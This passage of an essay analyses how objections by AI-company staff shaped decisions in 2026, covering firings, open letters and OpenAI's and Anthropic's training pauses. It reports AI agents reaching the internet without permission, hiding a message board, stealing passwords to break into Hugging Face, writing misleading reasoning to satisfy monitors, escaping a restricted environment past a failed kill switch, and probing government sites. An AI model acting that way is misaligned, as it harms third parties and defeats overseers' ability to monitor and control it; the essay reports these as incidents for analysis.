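Anthropic's responses varied. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the company had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. It told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Four days after the resignation, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had to slow the improvement of its models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to paddo, he then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

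paddo is scornful about this, and argues that agreeing with Coxon cost Amodei nothing and changed nothing. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, whereas Amodei's essay says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and leaves Anthropic to choose its own pace. On this reading, public agreement did what the "favorite dove" compliment did for Thomson. It made the objector respectable while somebody else kept the decision.

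That is possible, but people can agree about a danger and honestly disagree about what to do. Amodei also gave his own reasons, including how fast AI had been advancing since the summer. Others had raised the subject before Coxon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for slower development two days before the resignation, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter about it in July. It is hard to tell how different the essay would have been if Coxon had not resigned.

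The recognition came after Coxon had gone, so it can't have persuaded him to accept less power at work, but it did help him find influence elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that council speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify in October, while the council was considering a package of bills on AI. Unlike a pretraining researcher, city councillors can pass laws, though they can't stop a training run at Anthropic.

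Hubinger and Marks are closer to the people Thomson wrote about. They hold respected positions, say alarming things openly, and still take part in the work. Anthropic tolerated their statements while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when most companies would have tried to prevent them. But neither man used his post to ask Anthropic to stop a particular run or release. Whether their positions have given them influence or made their warnings routine depends on what they ask for in private and how often they get it.

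### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who worked on teams concerned with safety and with making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports what each says they were told.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher was given |
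|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research | How he communicated with METR, without details |
| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Jasmine Wang | Proposals for "pacing", a term she coined for slowing development so that safety can catch up | Accessing an executive's email |

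All three deny wrongdoing. Balesni denies sharing intellectual property and calls the explanation a pretext. Korbak points out that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she once needed access to the executive's inbox for work, and that the technical staff never removed it when she asked.

None of them was reported to have the right to stop a model. They had some authority, though, because an outside investigator who wanted to understand the attack depended on people like Korbak to explain the records. OpenAI gave Korbak that position and then ended it. In Baker and colleagues' terms, his authority was on loan, so the company could take it back.

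OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying its work requires "a high degree of trust".

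The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. An unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers days earlier, so they had no influence left at the company. The memo may have been meant to reassure their former colleagues, who could otherwise have concluded that the three were fired for their recommendations.

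An objection can also influence a company after the objector has left. If OpenAI keeps its evaluators and its models stay possible to monitor, the three will have got much of what they wanted despite no longer working there.

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of its Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent outside researchers a planning document with the sensitive parts removed, and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. Two such disputes may mean that OpenAI uses its information rules against critics, or that safety researchers break such rules more often than other employees because they have unusually good reasons to talk to outsiders, who do much of the work in their field.

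Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October with eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

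The lawmakers could also have asked how many other employees had disappearing messages switched on or old access to someone else's inbox, and what OpenAI did about them. The researchers' case would look much weaker if OpenAI fired all of those employees, and better if it fired only the three who worked closely with outside safety groups. Casar's group was in the minority in the House when it wrote, so it had little power to make OpenAI answer.

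### The warning before the attack

The same letter describes an objection that seems to have been right. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers write that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

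The two employees apparently had only the right to be heard. Nobody has reported that OpenAI praised or punished them. Their managers could refuse the objection by citing a launch date, so they didn't need to placate the employees with an award or a committee seat.

Constantin also reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. That would have been ample time to pause the tests, so proper monitoring might have prevented the attack. The result somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, since the people who built them already knew about the attack. A harder test would use an incident the builders had never seen and also count false alarms. But the two employees had complained about exactly this lack of monitoring, and OpenAI built the monitors after the attack.

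If OpenAI keeps the kind of record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, its board can look up the warning and see who overrode it.

### Doubts about models nobody has released

By November, the doubts had spread well beyond a few named people. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

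Researchers have often monitored a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. But sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy a human monitor. Several employees also thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

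The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of them had any power over a release. A company also can't publicly honour someone who won't give a name, so recognition is irrelevant to whatever influence they have, except perhaps in private meetings where managers may know who they are.

It is also too early to conclude that these employees have lost. The models they worried about were still unreleased when Mills wrote, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The staff may have persuaded their leaders, or the leaders may have reached the same conclusion from the same test results. Outsiders could not tell which had happened until an executive wanted to release a model and the staff still objected.

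One compromise under discussion is to keep the strongest models for use inside the companies. This would appear to give employees who objected only to a public release what they wanted, but unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, but did not say whether any employee had asked for the delay.

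## AI company cases in which objections changed a decision

Objections that succeed privately rarely become public, so the successes outsiders know about are mostly mass protests. The executives who gave way were usually under pressure from several sources. They may have respected the objectors, followed a written rule, or feared that good employees would leave. Journalists, customers or officials may have wanted the same change. Sometimes an accident had just proved the objectors right.

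### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Many employees learned of it only the following spring. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract expire, and a few days later it published a set of AI principles. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the company said it would not develop technology designed to cause harm or enable surveillance that violated international norms.

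These employees objected to what the military would do with their work, whereas Ines has found a fault in hers. But like Ines, they had no right to stop anything. In the earlier example, her threat to leave would fail because her resignation would cost her company 40 and a delay would cost it 500. If thirteen engineers were all ready to leave, losing them would cost it 520, more than the delay. Google had already lost about a dozen people and couldn't tell how many of the 4,000 would follow. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, but executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones, so giving it up cost more than the value of the contract itself.

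That year a much smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud division, refused to build a security feature that the company needed to bid for some sensitive military contracts, and a senior executive postponed it. Managers could have given the job to somebody else, as Ines's director could, but the nine were respected by their colleagues, who might also have refused. This is one of the few cases in which the objectors' standing probably helped.

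The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, so anyone who thought the analysis itself would get people killed gained little. Ines could be in the same position if her company held back its model and a competitor released a similar one a month later.

Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Google's leaders had written the promise themselves, so they could withdraw it without asking anyone who had signed the 2018 letter.

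A year later, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a new letter on military use. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories thought officials were exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that works only "if none of us know where the others stand". They hoped that signing together would make it easier for both companies to refuse.

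OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and said it kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff and customers criticised the agreement. Altman conceded the company had rushed, and within days OpenAI changed the wording to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans more explicitly. The signatories failed to get a joint refusal, but they may have contributed to the stricter wording. Their influence is hard to separate from that of customers, who were threatening to leave at the same time.

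Refusing had also become riskier. Google lost a contract and some future business in 2018, but no official punished it. In 2026 the companies could see that officials had punished Anthropic for refusing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Employees who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in April, but the policy did not change. On 17 May the news site Vox described the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. By 23 May the company was telling former employees that it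 would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

Kokotajlo's refusal probably mattered a lot, since readers readily believe someone who gives up a fortune to speak. But the company had known about his refusal for weeks and changed the policy only after the press coverage. His place on *Time* magazine's list came after the change, so it can't have contributed to it.

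This concession was also easy for OpenAI to make. It delayed no product, and the company was competing for researchers who had just read what they would have to sign when they left. Former employees gained the freedom to describe what they had seen, which is worth having, but the concession gave nobody a say over a training run or a launch.

### How OpenAI came to pause its training

The pause at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 affected training more directly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the events leading up to it, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives most of the later dates. Astra, the model in the lower rows of the table, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

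| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service; staff later rebuild it and resume the tests |
| 10–12 July | Agents find passwords for Hugging Face and break into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
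| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

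Immediately after the accident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman also said the attack had forced the company to pause training. He may have meant only the training of the research model that carried out most of the attack, as Forkast describes it. Either way, these first stoppages came before OpenAI had concluded anything about Astra, so the written rule on Critical models can't have caused them.

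The rule does help explain the August pause. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it reached its conclusion about Astra the night before publishing it and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that the company's framework had committed it to pausing at that level. Anyone inside OpenAI who wanted to slow down could now cite that commitment, whereas the engineers on the Challenger call had no such commitment to cite.

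But OpenAI also decided when the promise applied. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. It also let work on Astra continue where the new requirements were met. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

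According to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, a summary of an interview in *Time*, Altman also attributed the slowdown to research observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that models pursued aims their developers had not intended. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, whoever made those observations had some real authority, because Altman depended on them to know what the models were doing. But the observations may not have been objections, since a researcher can report a worrying result without asking anyone to stop.

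Fear of losing staff may also have mattered, since a two-week pause costs far less than replacing a research team. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Freedman is an outsider and was guessing, but his guess is plausible.

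Officials had also given OpenAI reason to be careful. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had forced the company to delay the full rollout of its previous model, GPT-5.6, and that export controls had taken two of Anthropic's models out of use for several weeks. If OpenAI expected officials to hold Astra back anyway, it had less to lose by slowing down first. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) cites a White House official who said the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release. Other AI executives were demanding a fuller account of the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promised one from a review that its board's safety committee would oversee.

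In its posts, OpenAI does not name anyone who asked for the pause. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decision publicly, but neither necessarily proposed it. The pause may have followed an employee's objections, or Altman may have decided on it alone. The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring were apparently right, but the company acted on the problem only after the attack. The public evidence does not support crediting the pause to them or to any other objector.

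The team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board, so their staff wiped it by accident while repairing something else, and agents rebuilt it within days. OpenAI doesn't say the team objected. But if the team had had the right to stop the run until somebody explained what the agents were doing, the explanation might have reached the security staff in June.

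OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". Some employees may therefore have gained a decision right that summer. An accident prompted the change, and there is no sign that praise for earlier objectors contributed to it.

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted on 28 August, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment despite the new safeguards, through a gap in the network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Days later, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents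 Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future. The August restart looks early, at least in hindsight, but nobody is publicly known to have objected to it.

### A protest that management signed

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down now.

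thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 a day later, and it eventually passed 1,300. The post includes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
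| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the LinkedIn totals also include people in jobs such as sales and recruitment. Senior people were much more likely to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman was not among the prominent signatories that thezvi lists, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours.

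Petitions usually put pressure on management, as the Maven letter did, but here management signed too. A sceptic could say that the companies absorbed the protest. Selznick described organisations that bring their critics into the leadership, and leaders joining the critics may have had much the same effect. Staff who were frightened by the Hugging Face attack could sign the petition, see their chief executive's name beside their own, and return to work on the next model. They had addressed their request to Washington, so no executive had to answer it.

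The statement's wording lends some support to this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, called it "softpedaling". He would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. OpenAI later used the softer word, "pacing", in the title of its August announcement, *Pacing model development*. About six weeks later, it fired Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term, though the disputed dismissal may have had nothing to do with pacing.

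A more generous reading is that the signatories won over their own executives. Amodei has now signed a statement that the world may need to buy time. When an engineer at Anthropic asks him for a two-week delay, he will find it harder to dismiss her as an alarmist, and in Baker and colleagues' terms he now has more to lose by overruling her. The mild wording also made it safer for people with stronger views to speak. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote alongside his signature that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, which would have been much riskier to say alone.

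Sending the request to Washington could also have been sensible. If each company is afraid to slow down alone, its staff can't solve the problem by persuading their own chief executive. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that the petition would work, arguing that open letters from staff succeed when they put pressure on managers, whereas this one was trying to change government policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such statements are very useful because officials know they can't judge the matter themselves and want backing from people who can.

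Some people in the industry thought the petition had worked within weeks. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, although in mid-August it had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post by Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI: "Pacing the frontier success story?"

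The dates make it doubtful that the petition caused the pauses. Altman was already talking about a pause in training when the petition appeared. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents of its own. In one, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. On 4 June Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way of pausing, so it was endorsing a position it already held. OpenAI's position had changed more, since in 2023 Altman had dismissed an open letter calling for a pause as "missing most technical nuance". Forkast attributes his change of mind to the attack. The petition may still have made the pauses longer, or made the companies more willing to announce them. Nolan observes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look careful.

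Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His distinction suggests a way to tell whether the companies absorbed the protest or the signatories gained influence. If the companies absorbed it, executives will cite it when they next refuse a pause, and say they have asked the government to arrange one for everybody. If the signatories gained influence, they should start to get pauses they could not have got in June, including some that were not forced by an accident. Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run to improve security, which could be one of these pauses, but nobody has said whether staff asked for it.

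The case of Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shows how difficult the evidence is to interpret. In early September he wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. Pachocki signed a staff petition, and under guidelines OpenAI published later in September, he could veto a training run. If he ever does so without an incident to cite, the generous reading will be much more plausible.

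### How long the gains lasted

The changes differ a great deal in how long they lasted, partly because some were much easier to undo.

| Change | How long it lasted | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Google's promise on weapons and surveillance | Six years and eight months | A decision by Google's leaders |
| Joint refusal that Google and OpenAI staff asked for | Never began | – |
| Release from OpenAI's exit agreements | Indefinite for the people released | Each former employee would have to sign again |
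| OpenAI's first pause in training | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | A decision by OpenAI's leaders |
| Anthropic's pause in training | Several weeks | A decision by Anthropic's leaders |
| Tools for pacing that "Pacing the Frontier" requested | Congress had passed no law to create them by December 2026 | – |

The release from the exit agreements is the most secure of these changes, because OpenAI gave up a claim against particular people and can't recover it without their agreement. It does less for future employees, whose contracts depend on company policy and the law. Google's promise seemed more ambitious, and it probably did restrain the company for some years. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its principles. Google also lacked some of the required certifications,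 so it might have lost the contract anyway.

A short delay can still be more useful than a long one. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, about as long as the ten working days that Ines could hold a release at the fifth rung of her ladder. During the pause, the company tightened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Astra still came out less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it might be at the Critical level. A company that can pause for two weeks when its chief executive is alarmed could probably do the same for an engineer, at least once or twice a year.

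Such gains may become harder for staff to win. thezvi warns that employees of AI companies will probably lose their leverage over time, and Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. If models take over enough of the engineers' work that each resignation, including Ines's, costs the company 10 instead of 40, thirteen resignations will cost it 130 instead of 520. The company will then accept the resignations rather than a delay that costs 500. If the company still wants to know when a model is hiding something, engineers who can tell might become more valuable instead.
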